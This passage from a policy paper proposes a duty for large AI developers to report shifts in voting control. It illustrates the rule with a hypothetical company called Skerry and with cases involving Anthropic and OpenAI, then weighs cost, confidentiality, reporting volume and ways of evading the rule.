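5. If an event needs the developer's approval, the developer reports it 30 days beforehand, or on the day it asks shareholders to approve it if that is earlier. For any other event, the developer and the person who gains the power each report within five business days of learning of it.

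People who agree to vote together would count as one person, even if they put nothing in writing. As in bank law, the regulator could presume that close relatives and companies under common control act together unless they show otherwise.

Each of the four steps at Skerry would lead to a report. Farah passes 25 per cent and then a third at step 1, gains ten points at step 2, and passes half at step 3. The second paragraph of the trigger covers the side letter. The reports also depend on each other. If Farah hid the two proxies, Skerry would calculate that the buyback had raised her from 22.5 to 24.3 per cent, and would see nothing to report.

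Anthropic's Class F share would clearly have triggered the duty, because it gave the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the general votes. The listing closed on 20 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and the company planned to issue the share immediately beforehand. Thirty days' notice would therefore have been due on about 21 October, only five days before the public registration statement. The alternative deadline, the day Anthropic sent its shareholders the proposal, matters more. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, citing people familiar with the planning, that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the new structure.

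SEC staff may have seen the terms even earlier, in the confidential draft. The trigger would matter most at a company that created such a share and stayed private. A report would not imply wrongdoing, either. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

A sale like OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer should not trigger the duty to report. Only about 1.3 per cent of the company changed hands, and no published account mentions a right to appoint directors. Even a single buyer of all the shares sold would have had to report only if the purchase raised an existing holding above one of the thresholds.

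However, tender offers should not be exempt as a category. Skerry's buyback looks just as routine, but it gives Farah a majority because it follows the two proxies. If it had come first, it would have left her with 24.3 per cent and no duty to report.

### Cost

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended ending ownership reports from US companies as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners (Bramwell, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). SEC chairman Paul Atkins has made a related complaint about public companies. In testimony quoted by Lynn (2026), he blamed rules that create "more friction than benefit" and said the number of listed companies had fallen by roughly 40 per cent from more than 7,800 in the mid-1990s.

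Neither argument is strong against requiring a short notice from a few very large developers. They would have to file it even if they stayed private, so it would give them no new reason to avoid going public.

Complying would still take a nontrivial amount of work. Skerry's lawyers would have to question the manager of every SPV to establish the baseline, and some managers would have to ask the fund above them. A developer could reduce this work by approving share transfers only if its questions are answered.

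### Trade secrets and investors' privacy

A contract for computing power can reveal prices, capacity and launch plans, so in many cases the developer could file only the clauses about control. But some clauses are both commercial terms and a source of influence, as Microsoft's consent terms at OpenAI were, so the regulator would sometimes need the whole contract. A leak could do real damage, which is a good reason to keep the number of recipients small and to publish only a sentence such as "a supplier can block the removal of the chief executive".

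The duty covers only people who direct votes, which makes investors' privacy easier to protect. Hana and Farah would appear in the report on Skerry, but a retired teacher with $20,000 in one of the SPVs would not. People at risk of violence could ask the regulator to withhold their names, as they can in Britain.

A duty limited to control would miss some things other officials want to know. For example, it would not have revealed the SpaceX investors with addresses in China, Hong Kong or Russia, whose names came out in court, if those investors had no say over votes. A government worried about foreign money would need a separate rule on economic stakes.

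### Too many reports

A regulator that receives hundreds of trivial notices may overlook an important one. The duty could borrow two exclusions from the Federal Reserve's rule: a revocable proxy for a single shareholder meeting, and a share split that leaves everybody's proportions substantially the same. The trigger would also exclude large transfers of value that carry no votes. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund. A 5 per cent test based on value might require notice of that transfer, although it moved no ordinary votes.

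It is harder to say whether the duty should cover standard investor vetoes, because most give little control but some can become powerful, as OpenAI's restructuring suggests. Requiring one notice per funding round, listing the vetoes granted in it, would be a tolerable compromise.

### Evasion

Farah could try to stay below the thresholds by adding votes slowly. The 5-point test measures the change since the last report, so three gains of two points each would still trigger it. She could also put Skerry under a holding company and collect votes there. The duty should therefore extend to any parent that controls a developer, and Ball's definition of control would work here.

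A loan can shift control more subtly, because a lender with a claim on Farah's shares may be able to influence her votes, or take the shares if she defaults. The Federal Reserve's rule counts a pledge of voting shares as an acquisition, and presumes that someone who acquires a defaulted loan secured by such shares has acquired the shares too. It also requires foreign banks to report loans secured by 25 per cent or more of a class of a state member bank's voting shares. The OCC (2023) has a sensible exception for people who take over a loan and can show that they do not expect repayment to come from the shares. An AI rule could treat a large pledge as a reportable event on the same terms.

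A duty to report would not cover an investor who simply agrees with the founder every time. If Hana never signed a proxy but always voted as Farah wished, a regulator might suspect an agreement but could not prove one from the votes alone. If the two had made a secret agreement, the duty would at least mean that they had to lie to the regulator to keep it hidden.
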